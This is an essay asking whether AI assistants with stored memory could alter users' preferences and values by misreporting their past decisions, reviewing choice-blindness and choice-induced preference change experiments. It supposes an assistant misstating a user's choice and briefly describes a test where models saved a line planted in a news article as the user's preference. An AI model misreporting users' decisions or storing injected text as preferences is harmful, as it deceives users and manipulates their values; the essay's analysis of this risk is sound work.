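# Can AI assistants change what users value by misreporting their past choices?

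## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT keep notes about their users and refer to those notes in later conversations. Sometimes the notes are wrong. Suppose a user spends an evening discussing a job offer abroad with an assistant and then turns the offer down. Some months later, the user mentions feeling restless at work, and the assistant says "you were leaning towards going". The user may have leaned that way at some point, but not by the end of the evening. Perhaps the note covers the half hour when going looked attractive and omits the decision to decline. The user remembers the evening only roughly and doesn't correct the assistant. When a recruiter next calls, the user listens with more interest than before.

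Whether that last part would happen is an open question. Since 2005, experiments have shown that people often don't object when someone hands them an option they rejected and presents it as their choice, and that some later prefer it. An assistant that misstates its users' decisions might influence them in a similar way, possibly without anyone intending it. More seriously, many small shifts of this kind could change what a person values.

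The argument for this is a chain of five steps:

1. The assistant's notes hold a wrong record of what the user decided.
2. The assistant repeats the wrong record to the user.
3. The user accepts it.
4. The user's later choices shift towards the option in the report.
5. The shifts persist, and spread to other choices.

Each step will happen in only some of the cases that reach it, so the fractions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant repeated half of its wrong records, that users accepted half of what it repeated, and that a fifth of the accepted reports shifted a later choice. Then one wrong record in twenty would shift a later choice, and that shift might not last.

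### Preference, attitude and value

A preference is a ranking of particular options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", and strict preference as one-way, so someone who strictly prefers staying to going does not also strictly prefer going to staying. If ≻ stands for strict preference, a preference reverses when *staying ≻ going* becomes *going ≻ staying*.

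Often the user has no complete preference to reverse. Some incomplete preferences could be completed in several ways, and nothing yet settles which one the person will arrive at. A user who turned the job down over its salary may never have worked out whether they wanted to live abroad. A false report could lead that user to form a preference about living abroad without reversing an existing one.

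Economists mostly treat preferences as mental evaluations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, a changed choice is evidence of a changed preference but not proof, since a person might also choose differently just to look consistent. Economists have largely not adopted Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices alone, under which anyone who chooses differently has a different preference.

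An attitude is a stance on an issue or, more broadly, a like or dislike. According to *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021), people can have attitudes about almost anything, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. The user's general view of working abroad is an attitude.

A value is a lasting, general standard that guides many choices. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of values. Schwartz (2022) stresses that values reach beyond specific actions and situations, that people use them to judge actions, policies and other people, and that each person ranks them by importance. The theory's ten basic values include security, tradition, self-direction and stimulation. The important question in the example is how much weight the user gives to self-direction and stimulation when they conflict with security.

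So a user who comes to want the job abroad may not have changed any value. The preference could come from a taste for novelty, from debts, or from a partner who has already moved. A change in values should also affect decisions unrelated to jobs, such as how to save or where to spend a holiday. Other values should change too. In experiments that Hanel and colleagues review, raising the importance of one value also raised the importance of neighbouring values in Schwartz's scheme and lowered that of opposing ones, so a user who came to care more about stimulation should care less about security.

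Values are also harder to change. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes them as close to people's sense of who they are, rarely questioned, and uncomfortable to have challenged. Milton Rokeach, whose work Schwartz built on, held that values influence attitudes but not the reverse. If Rokeach was right, changes in preferences would not lead to changes in values, however many preferences shifted. His view looks too strict, because people also cite values to justify attitudes they already hold, and citing a value might make it more important to them. But this is a separate mechanism and needs its own evidence.

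Values do change when circumstances do. Steinert reports on a study that followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and people who moved from Poland to Britain. The migrants' values changed most. This complicates the example a little, because a false report that tipped the user's decision to move abroad might change the user's values through the move itself, without any accumulation of small shifts.

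### What counts as a misreport

A misreport is an assistant's statement about a user's earlier decision that does not match what the user decided, whether by error or by design. If the user decided not to go somewhere, "You were leaning towards going" is a misreport, even if it was true at some point in the original conversation. A wrong note becomes a misreport only when the assistant repeats it in a reply. A wrong guess about the user's character is not a misreport, though it may come from the same faulty notes. False feedback is an experimenter's untrue statement to a participant about what the participant chose or answered.

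Misreports differ from persuasion, which gives reasons. Steinert describes persuasion as an invitation to reconsider. An assistant that argued for the job abroad, citing the pay or the chance to learn a language, would give the user something to weigh and perhaps reject. A misreport contains no argument, so if it has an effect, the user has supplied the reasons. An assistant can also combine the two, as in "you already liked the idea, and the pay is better too".

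A misreport of a user's past choices can be harder to check than false news. A user who reads a false story about another country's visa rules can look the rules up. If the user talked a decision through alone with an assistant, the only evidence may be the old chat and the user's own memory. The experiments suggest that people can't rely on catching such an error, even though they tend to assume that they know their own choices.

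### The 2005 face experiment

Choice blindness is the finding that people often accept an option they did not choose, and give reasons for it, when someone presents it as their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

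On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the wrong photograph. The experimenter had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a photograph, the experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with a sleeve. About two seconds later, the participant picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain what they liked about it.

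Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 participants and 354 swaps. Participants reacted at once to 46 swaps (13%), counting any sign that something had gone wrong. The researchers then interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who now recalled something odd pick out the suspect pictures. Including these later detections, participants caught no more than 26% of the swaps.

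Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference to how often people caught the swaps. People who could look for as long as they wanted caught somewhat more swaps than people who had two or five seconds, but even when the faces were dissimilar, they caught no more than 27% at the time.

Independent raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some reasons could only have come from the new photograph. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a blonde woman and then explains the choice by her dark hair. Sincerely giving reasons that cannot have been the real ones is called confabulation. Other reasons still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn,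 so the original choice sometimes still influenced the explanation after the swap.

Participants were largely unaware that they were susceptible to these effects. After the experiment, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment like it to people who had noticed nothing, and 84% thought they would have noticed the switch.

The result is about people who are not on guard, which probably describes most users in conversation with an assistant. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have caught the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. The word "blindness" also needs qualifying, because acceptance means letting a false report stand without correcting it, and a person can do that while knowing it is false. The pupil measurements in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* indicate that many participants do notice and keep quiet, which is called covert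 detection. It is less obvious why someone who silently rejects a report would later come to prefer what it described.

### From photographs to assistants

Assistant memory is a set of notes about a user that an AI product stores outside the model and adds to later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these notes can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as email, but they do not keep every detail. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" also combines material from many conversations, without the user having to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. Users can read and correct a summary of the result, but it may leave out some of what the memory draws on.

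Evidence that such notes can be wrong comes from tests on the models, without human participants. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), for instance, two models summarised a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and every time they saved that line as the user's preference. This is a false record of a preference, which is similar to a false record of a decision but not the same. The claim that a wrong note leads to a wrong sentence in a reply is an inference from what the notes are for.

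The evidence for acceptance comes from experiments with people, which now cover more than choices between faces. *Choice Blindness*, a summary by the group behind the 2005 study, lists jam, tea, money gambles and moral judgements among the later materials. The experiment closest to the assistant case is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written responses, and on some trials the next page showed them the other response under a heading that said they had selected it. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. But they had made the choice moments earlier, about unfamiliar text, and nothing in their lives depended on it, whereas the user with the job offer made an important decision months ago. The importance should make that decision easier to remember and the delay should make it harder, and these experiments cannot show which effect would be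 stronger.

Human experiments also support the shift in later choices. In a version of the face study described in *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), participants saw the same pairs a second time and picked the same face again in 93% of ordinary trials and 56% of swapped ones. The difference is large, but a preference between two strangers' faces is probably about as easy to change as preferences get. It is again an inference that the result applies to choices about jobs, and to misreporting by a sentence in a chat window instead of a photograph.

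Persistence and spread depend most on inference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarises earlier findings that people came to like the swapped-in option more, and mentions an interval of seconds. For the user in the example, the shift would have to last from one conversation until a recruiter's call some weeks later, and then affect decisions about other things. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Current Research* (2021) describes people who change their preferences based on what they believe they chose before, but it does not show that their values change.

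## Whether choosing something makes people like it more

The idea that accepting a false report of a past choice changes a user's preferences assumes that people come to like an option more when they believe they chose it. Half a century before the face experiment, psychologists were studying a simpler claim, that people come to like an option more when they really did choose it. They call this effect choice-induced preference change, which also includes coming to like the rejected option less. It would be surprising if imagined choices had this effect and real ones did not. The standard experiment would give the same result even if nobody's preferences changed, a flaw that emerged only after the evidence had looked strong for decades.

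### Brehm's experiment

The standard experiment goes back to the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1956 paper *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. Brehm asked 225 students at the University of Minnesota, all women, to rate the desirability of eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, from 1 to 8. The students thought they were taking part in consumer research. Brehm then offered each student a choice between two of the products as payment and placed the chosen one with her belongings. Later she rated all eight again. This sequence of rating, choosing and rating again is called the free-choice paradigm.

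The second ratings of the two products were further apart than the first. Some students chose between products they had rated about a point apart and then read nothing more about them. In this group the chosen product gained 0.26 points and the rejected one lost 0.66, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle. Psychologists call the sum of the gain and the loss, here 0.92 points, the spread. Another 30 students received a product as a gift without choosing it, and their ratings of it did not change, so owning the product was not the cause.

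Brehm was testing the theory of cognitive dissonance, which predicts that ratings spread apart more when the two options are closely matched, because giving up a good alternative is uncomfortable. Among students who read short reports on the two products before the second rating, ratings spread by 0.79 points for closely matched pairs and only 0.11 for unequal pairs. Among students who didn't read the reports, the figures were 0.92 and 0.62, a difference that could have been due to chance.

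One detail attracted little attention at the time. Brehm left out 48 students because they had chosen the product they had rated lower.

### The objection from noisy ratings

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that the free-choice paradigm will produce a spread even when preferences don't change. Their proof assumes that ratings partly reflect what people like, that choices do too, and that ratings are not perfectly accurate. All three assumptions are hard to deny. On the third, for example, someone who rates fifteen pictures twice in ten minutes will rarely give the same ratings both times.

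Suppose a person rates two holiday destinations, Lisbon and Oslo, and gives both a 5. The person likes Lisbon slightly more, with a true value of 5.5 against 4.5 for Oslo, but the first ratings did not show the difference. The person chooses Lisbon over Oslo, then rates both again. The errors in the second ratings are new, so on average those ratings match the true values.

| | True value | First rating | Second rating (average) | Change |
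|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon (chosen) | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Oslo (rejected) | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The spread is a full point, even though the person liked Lisbon more all along. The choice only indicated which rating was about to go up. A researcher who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that choosing Lisbon had made the person like it more.

People don't always pick what they like best, so let *p* be the probability that this person picks Lisbon. If they pick Oslo, the chosen destination loses half a point and the rejected one gains half a point, for a spread of −1. The average spread is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is 0.6 points when *p* is 80%. It is zero only when *p* is 50%, because the choice then carries no information about what the person likes.

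The same thing happens when the first ratings differ. Suppose many people rate Lisbon one point above Oslo. If their preferences are stable and their ratings are right on average, the gap will again average one point the second time. But those who choose Lisbon will mostly be people who prefer it by more than a point, and those who choose Oslo will mostly be people who prefer Lisbon by less than a point or not at all. On the second rating, the gap therefore grows among those who chose Lisbon and shrinks or reverses among those who chose Oslo, so in both groups the chosen city's rating rises relative to the rejected one's.

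This makes Brehm's exclusion of 48 students a problem, because they were the people most likely to have misrated the products the first time. Excluding such people from the choice groups, but not from a comparison group that never chose, makes the groups different from the start. Brehm checked whether the exclusion could explain the main result and concluded that it could not, since the excluded students' ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. But Chen and Risen proved that ratings would move this way even if preferences were stable. Brehm's correction for drifting ratings doesn't help either, because he calculated it from products that were not part of any choice.

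The error is easier to see with choices than with ratings. Chen and Risen discuss a 2007 experiment in which Egan, Santos and Bloom took three items that a four-year-old liked equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected item against the third. Children picked the rejected item 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had made no first choice. This gap could appear even if rejecting the item did not make children like it less. Suppose each child actually had a slight preference for some items over others. There are six ways to rank three items, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B. In two of those three, C also ranks above B, so the rejected item should win only about a third of the time, with no change in preference. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*,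 compare the mistake to misunderstanding the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which people overlook the information in the host's choice of door.

Chen and Risen also measured how much spread appears when no choice could have caused it. They had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose before the second ranking. The other half chose after it, an order known as rate-rate-choose, so their choice could not have affected either ranking. The spread was 2.20 ranks in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

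In that experiment students made a dozen choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, which may have made each choice feel unimportant. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second version in which 100 students knew they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 ranks when the choice came between the two rankings and 0.94 when it came after both. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The artefact made up about four fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment and half of it in the second. The rest could be a real effect of choosing, but the experiments are too small to establish it.

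The extra spread that older studies found between closely matched options doesn't show that choosing changes preferences either. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ran 10,000 simulations of an experiment on people whose true preferences never changed. Hard choices produced a clear spread and easy choices almost none, just as dissonance theory predicts. This is because when someone rates one item far above another, the choice between them is predictable and reveals little that the ratings had not.

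### Choices made blind

In the formula above, the artefact disappears if the choice has nothing to do with what the person likes, because *p* is then 50%. The person must still believe that the choice was theirs. This kind of experiment is called a blind choice. It closely resembles a misreport, since the participant learns of a "choice" that does not reflect any preference.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to go there. They told participants that the next task was about subliminal decisions, and that the names of two destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to read. In fact, a string of symbols flashed up for two thousandths of a second. Participants pressed the left or right key for the destination they preferred. Two names appeared only after they had chosen,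 usually a pair the participant had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side they had picked.

Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose and ratings of the rejected ones stayed the same. Two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, saw a computer choose and pressed a key to confirm which destination it had picked. Their ratings did not change. The effect therefore seems to depend on people thinking the choice was their own, and not just on a star marking one of the options.

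The effect was small, about a tenth of a point or less on the six-point scale. Sharot, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), called it "much smaller than what we usually see" with ordinary choices. The statistical support is also weak. The rise for chosen destinations was significant, but the more demanding comparison between chosen and rejected destinations was not significant on the usual two-sided test.

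In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) adapted the method to computer-generated faces in four experiments with 20 to 22 people each. When people were asked to pick the face they preferred, they later gave higher ratings to the faces they had supposedly picked. When they were asked to pick the face they did not prefer, the ratings did not change. In another experiment, participants picked the preferred face on some trials and the rounder face on others, and the ratings of the faces they had "chosen" rose only when the question was about preference. A supposed choice therefore seems to increase liking only when people take it as a sign of what they like.

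In the remaining experiment, Nakamura and Kawabata explained the trick immediately after the choices and before the second ratings. They told participants, in writing and in person, that the choices could not have reflected their preferences. Participants still rated the chosen faces higher than before. Every participant received this explanation, so it may have weakened the effect without removing it. If the finding also applies to misreports, a user who later learns that an assistant misreported their choice might not return entirely to their earlier preference.

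A 2014 face experiment with false feedback provides another answer to Chen and Risen. Participants' real choices had favoured the other face, so the artefact should work against the finding.

### How large the effect is on average

Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies with suitable controls, including Chen and Risen's two experiments and the blind choices between holidays. They found a Cohen's *d* of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Cohen's *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. An earlier pooling of 18 studies, most of them exposed to the artefact, gave 0.61. If two groups have normally distributed scores and differ by a *d* of 0.26, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower one about 57% of the time.

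A much larger collection of studies has since given a higher figure than those four. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that all used some correction for the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. They found a *d* of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several statistical methods, including a Bayesian one, supported a real effect. The researchers also checked for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more easily than null ones, and found no evidence that it explained the result.

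This is the best evidence that choosing changes preferences, though the true figure may be somewhat lower. The studies averaged about 51 participants each, and small studies are the most likely to go unpublished when they find nothing. Checks for publication bias rely on published results and can miss it. The corrections for the artefact also differ in quality. Izuma and Murayama criticise one that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues introduced in 2012. It takes two equally rated items and pairs one with something better, so that people reject it, and the other with something worse, so that people choose it. The main analysis leaves out cases where people choose unexpectedly, which lets some of the artefact back in. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still found an effect when they kept every case, but its size can't be estimated from that analysis.

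### Paid choices between lotteries

Alós-Ferrer later took the same idea further with Granic in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), but they did not find the effect. They wanted to know whether economists, who routinely infer what people want from what they have chosen, need to worry about choices changing preferences. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis in advance, and the journal assessed the plan before they collected any data. They also wanted to avoid deception, which ruled out fake subliminal images.

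They solved this by making the right choice obvious. Each participant saw a target lottery next to an alternative that was plainly worse or better. The figures below are for one of the eight targets, in the version of the experiment that changed the odds.

| Lottery | Chance of higher prize | Higher prize | Lower prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 32% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Worse alternative | 27% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
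| Better alternative | 37% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Later rival | 38% | £3.70 | £1.70 |

The target dominates the worse alternative because it offers the same prizes with a greater chance of the higher one. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore take the target, however they feel about risk. For the same reason, anyone offered the better alternative should reject the target. Each participant saw a better or worse alternative at random, so chance also determined whether they chose or rejected the target, although every choice was free and nobody was misled. Since the choice was obvious, it revealed nothing about a participant's taste for risk.

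In the later test, participants chose between the target and a rival lottery, neither of which dominates the other. In the example, the target offers a bigger top prize, but the rival offers a better chance of winning its top prize. If choosing something makes people like it more, participants who had earlier chosen the target should pick it more often than those who had rejected it. One of each participant's sixteen choices was played out for real money, and participants received an average of £3.09 for less than seven minutes.

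Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited 840 people online, 720 for the main comparison and 120 for a baseline group that saw unrelated lotteries first. They excluded 132 people who had taken a dominated lottery at least once and lost the data of two others, which left 586 in the main comparison. Participants who had chosen the targets picked them in an average of 6.05 of the eight later choices, compared with 6.02 for participants who had rejected them and 6.06 for the baseline group. Adding the excluded people back did not change the result.

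This experiment has more than a quarter as many participants as all 43 studies in the meta-analysis combined, and its plan left little freedom to search for a positive result. Its weak point is that four of the eight later choices were easy. Between 86% and 98% of participants picked the target in those, so an earlier choice could do little to raise the figure. In the four harder pairs, participants picked the target about 60% of the time after choosing it and 58% after rejecting it, a gap that chance can easily explain. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned for 650 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, but ended up with slightly fewer. The experiment would very probably have detected an effect of 0.4 but could have missed one of 0.1.

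### Why the results differ

Alós-Ferrer and Granic argue that the studies that found an effect used vague options, relied on ratings instead of choices, and attached no money to the answers. These differences don't all seem equally important.

Whether choosing something makes people like it more probably depends on how vaguely it is described. If a holiday is described only as "Greece", someone who believes they picked it has to fill in the rest, and can think about the islands and forget about the heat. A gamble with a 32% chance of £4.70 leaves very little to fill in. A job abroad is much more like the holiday than the gamble, especially for a user who has never worked out whether they want to live in another country.

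The use of ratings can explain part of the gap, because a shift of a tenth of a point might be real but too small to change which option a person chooses. But choices can change too, as they did when Johansson, Hall and Chater showed people the same pairs of faces a second time.

Money seems to matter less. Brehm's students expected to take their product home, and Chen and Risen found more evidence of a real effect when students were certain to get the print they chose. However, choices in the blind-choice experiments with holidays and faces had no real consequences, and Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions might give different results.

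Another difference, which may matter more than any of these, is whether participants thought their choices reflected their tastes. Participants in the lottery experiment knew they had taken the target because it paid better than the alternative on the screen, so they could learn nothing about their own tastes from the choice. They also gave up nothing by choosing it. Participants in the blind-choice experiments thought their choices showed what they secretly preferred. When Nakamura and Kawabata changed only this feature, by asking participants to pick the rounder face, the rise in liking disappeared. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect may require a trade-off, which their design deliberately removed.

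If so, the lottery result is weak evidence against the worry about AI assistants. An assistant that says "You were leaning towards going" is describing a decision with a real trade-off and presenting it as a sign of what the user wanted. The result would be more relevant if the assistant misreported which of two otherwise identical flights the user had booked because it was cheaper. But no experiment described here varies vagueness, payment and trade-offs one at a time, so this explanation of the conflict is still a guess.

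### How long the change lasts

*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) has the longest follow-up. People rated holiday destinations before choosing between them, a few minutes afterwards, and 2.5 to 3 years later. Destinations they had chosen over an equally rated alternative still had higher ratings after the delay than before the choice.

But these choices were ordinary rather than blind, so part of the spread must be Chen and Risen's artefact. To estimate that part, the researchers used a second group. A computer made this group's original choices, and the participants chose for themselves only at the end, about three years after their first ratings. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this works, because a choice made three years later may reflect less accurately what someone liked at the start. They also point out that the study reports no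 significant difference between the two groups' ratings after the delay. The first session produced usable data from 39 people, but only 18 took part in the follow-up, nine in each group.

The odour experiments in *When Flexibility Is Stable* provide better evidence, though over a shorter period. In one, people chose between odours before smelling them, so their choices could not reflect existing preferences. Their ratings still shifted in favour of the odours they had chosen, and the shift was stable over time.

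Other work suggests that much of the change fades. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, studied 178 people choosing between snack foods. Some of them rated both snacks on sliders while they were still deciding. Their ratings of the two snacks moved apart before they reported a choice, then moved partway back together in the final ratings soon afterwards. Lee and Holyoak also cite earlier studies in which the gap between ratings shrank within ten days, or within fifteen minutes when people had other tasks to do.

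The timing of preference change matters for misreports because people may change their preferences while thinking a decision through, and a false report involves no such thinking. Blind-choice experiments show that some change can happen without it, but the change they found was small. A misreport would also have to overcome any effect of the user's real decision. If choosing changes preferences at all, someone who spent an evening weighing up a job abroad and turned it down has probably come to like staying a little more. The blind-choice experiments cannot show whether a misreport would overcome that, because their participants had never chosen between the two options before. Participants in false-feedback experiments had made a real choice only moments earlier, and had picked the option they were then told they had rejected.

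## Whether people notice a false report of their own choice

A user who corrects a misreport has probably solved the problem, because the assistant can fix its note and the user has restated the real decision. The worry is about users who say nothing. In the 2005 face experiment, people said nothing at the time about 87% of the swaps, and in experiments with other materials that share has ranged from about 40% to 91%. Researchers disagree about what the silence means, since many of the people who said nothing may have noticed the swap.

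### How often people object

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, ran a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so an experimenter could turn it over and serve the other flavour. Shoppers were then asked to try their favourite again and explain why they preferred it. When they were given the wrong product, they objected at once in about 14% of cases. Others said at the end that they had noticed something, or remarked that the flavour had become stronger or sweeter without realising it was a different one. Counting all of these, shoppers detected about a third of the swaps.

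McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied a more important decision, though a hypothetical one. Their 98 participants divided a pension contribution among three to six funds, spending nearly five minutes on each portfolio. The experimenters then showed them the portfolio with one fund replaced. About a quarter of participants noticed when the new fund resembled the old one. Of those who missed that swap, a third noticed a later swap for a much riskier or safer fund.

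People are better at noticing false reports of their opinions. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) gave 118 people a political survey and asked them to explain some of their answers. The researchers had reversed three of those answers, and participants corrected 58% of the reversals. In an earlier survey on moral questions, according to Wu, people caught between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time.

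| Material | People | Share of swaps they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written responses (Wu) | 50 | 9% |
| Faces, with a card trick (2005) | 120 | 13% |
| Jam and tea (Hall and colleagues) | 180 | 14% |
| Faces on a computer (Taya and colleagues) | 32 | 17% |
| Pension funds (McLaughlin and Somerville) | 98 | 29–37%, including a few later reports |
| Political opinions (Strandberg and colleagues) | 118 | 58% |

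Some of the variation comes from how researchers count detections. Wu counted an objection only when a participant wrote that the response on the page was not the one they had picked. Of the 50 participants, 39 did not object in this way to any of their four swaps. But nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Similarly, in the experiment by Taya and colleagues, 12 of the 32 participants objected at least once during the task, and another 12 mentioned the swaps afterwards when asked a general question about problems.

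Very similar experiments can also give very different figures. Two from Lund University, where the 2005 group works, showed faces on a screen and let people click an option saying they preferred the other face. In *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), 76 participants detected 59% of the swaps. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023), 80 participants rejected only 23%. It is not clear why the rates differ, and no single rate can safely be applied to users of an assistant.

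### What makes people object

People object more when the two options are very different. Shoppers caught more swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam than between blackcurrant and blueberry, though still fewer than half. The evidence for faces is mixed. How similar the faces were made no difference in the 2005 experiment, but in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), people objected less often when the two faces were about equally attractive.

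In both experiments in that paper, people who had felt surer of a choice were also more likely to object when the computer misreported it. Grassi and colleagues also review studies of choices about things people knew or cared about. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. People who answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught nearly every change to their answers. People were also more likely to correct a false report when they had strong attitudes, including in a 2018 study of political opinions.

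Offering a reward has not had the same effect. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift. This made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers who expected a gift detected fewer swaps (20%, compared with 46% for the other shoppers). Grassi and colleagues told some participants that good choices would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 coupons, but this didn't help either. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, found that 87 adolescents objected to about a tenth of swaps, however relevant the choice was to them. So already having a firm view seems to help people notice a swap much more than a prize does.

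The pension experiment suggests that care and knowledge also help people notice a swap. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of noticing by about 4 percentage points, and each correct answer in a short financial quiz raised it by 8 points. Each additional fund in the portfolio lowered it by 6 points. Users may similarly find it hard to notice one misreported decision when an assistant's summary reports several others correctly.

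Hall and colleagues accept that choice blindness has limits, and joke that everyone would notice if the minister at a wedding swapped the spouse. Turning down a job abroad is a major decision, more like choosing a spouse than choosing a jam at a tasting, so a user who had done so would probably object if an assistant said "you decided to go". "You were leaning towards going" is harder to reject, because it is closer to what happened and may briefly have been true.

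### People who notice and say nothing

The main challenge to choice blindness is that people who say nothing about a false report may still have noticed it. Grassi and colleagues showed 41 people thirty pairs of colour photographs and asked them to pick the more beautiful one in each pair. On eight of the trials, the computer displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds and asked the participant to explain aloud why they had chosen it. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special. They then explained the swaps and asked participants to mark, on a sheet showing all thirty pairs, the ones they thought the computer had swapped.

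Participants objected to 185 of the 328 swaps (56%) as they happened. Of 138 swaps they did not object to, they later marked 115 (83%) as swapped, and they rarely marked a pair that the computer had not swapped. Thirty of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before the researchers explained anything. Ten people never objected during the task, yet they later marked an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else.

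Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People who objected only some of the time often thought at first that they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten also said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Confabulation is sincere, so people who knowingly make up reasons are not confabulating, though a listener might not be able to tell the difference.

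The results for faces were weaker. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, as in the 2005 study. They objected aloud to 110 of 184 swaps (60%). Of 68 that they let pass, they later marked only 20 (29%) on the sheet. They also marked about 9% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped, so guessing could account for roughly six of the 20. But they failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had objected to, so they probably also left unmarked some that they had noticed without saying so.

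Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people noticed 66% of the swaps they did not report. Most of that figure comes from the colour photographs, which are much easier to remember than strangers' faces. The researchers also say that up to 80% of participants in the first experiment noticed swaps without reporting them, but this counts everyone who left at least one swap unreported.

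The groups were small, and eight swaps each is a lot. People objected more as the experiment went on, which suggests that the early swaps put them on guard. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first one, although 31 later marked it on the sheet. The researchers acknowledge that someone who noticed nothing at the time could look at a pair on the sheet, remember picking one photograph and explaining the other, and work out that there had been a swap. This can't explain all the marks, because so many people mentioned the swaps before hearing about them. But they may have noticed only some of the swaps that they later marked.

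The Lund researchers had already considered whether people noticed the trick but kept quiet. Hall and colleagues point out that their shoppers heard about the trick before saying whether they had noticed it, which should have tempted them to claim that they had. People in these experiments often react with surprise or disbelief when they learn the truth. Shoppers who missed a swap were also as confident in their choice as those who were given the jam they had chosen.

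The experiment by Vogel and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that politeness explains everything. Participants picked a face by dragging a cursor to it. They accepted the wrong face in 77% of ordinary swaps, but in only 27% when the program visibly pulled the cursor towards it. They could object in the same way both times, so they were not simply unwilling to object, though they may have found it easier when they could blame a faulty mouse. In a third version, the cursor went to the wrong place but the face they wanted still appeared, and participants rejected it 59% of the time. They seem to have judged what they had chosen partly by whether the cursor had gone where they meant it to.

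### What people's pupils show

Pupils widen when people are surprised, so measuring them can help check whether people notice a swap without relying on what they are willing to say. Grassi and colleagues had usable pupil recordings from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In both, pupils were wider after swaps than after correct reports, even when the person did not object. After swaps, pupils were about equally wide whether or not the person objected, and a test that used pupil size to distinguish the two cases did no better than chance.

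When people neither objected to a swap of colour photographs nor marked it later, their pupils did not clearly widen, as one would expect if they had missed the swap, but there were only 16 such trials. With faces, pupils did widen on such swaps. Either people noticed the swap and then forgot it, or pupils can respond to a mismatch that the person is not aware of.

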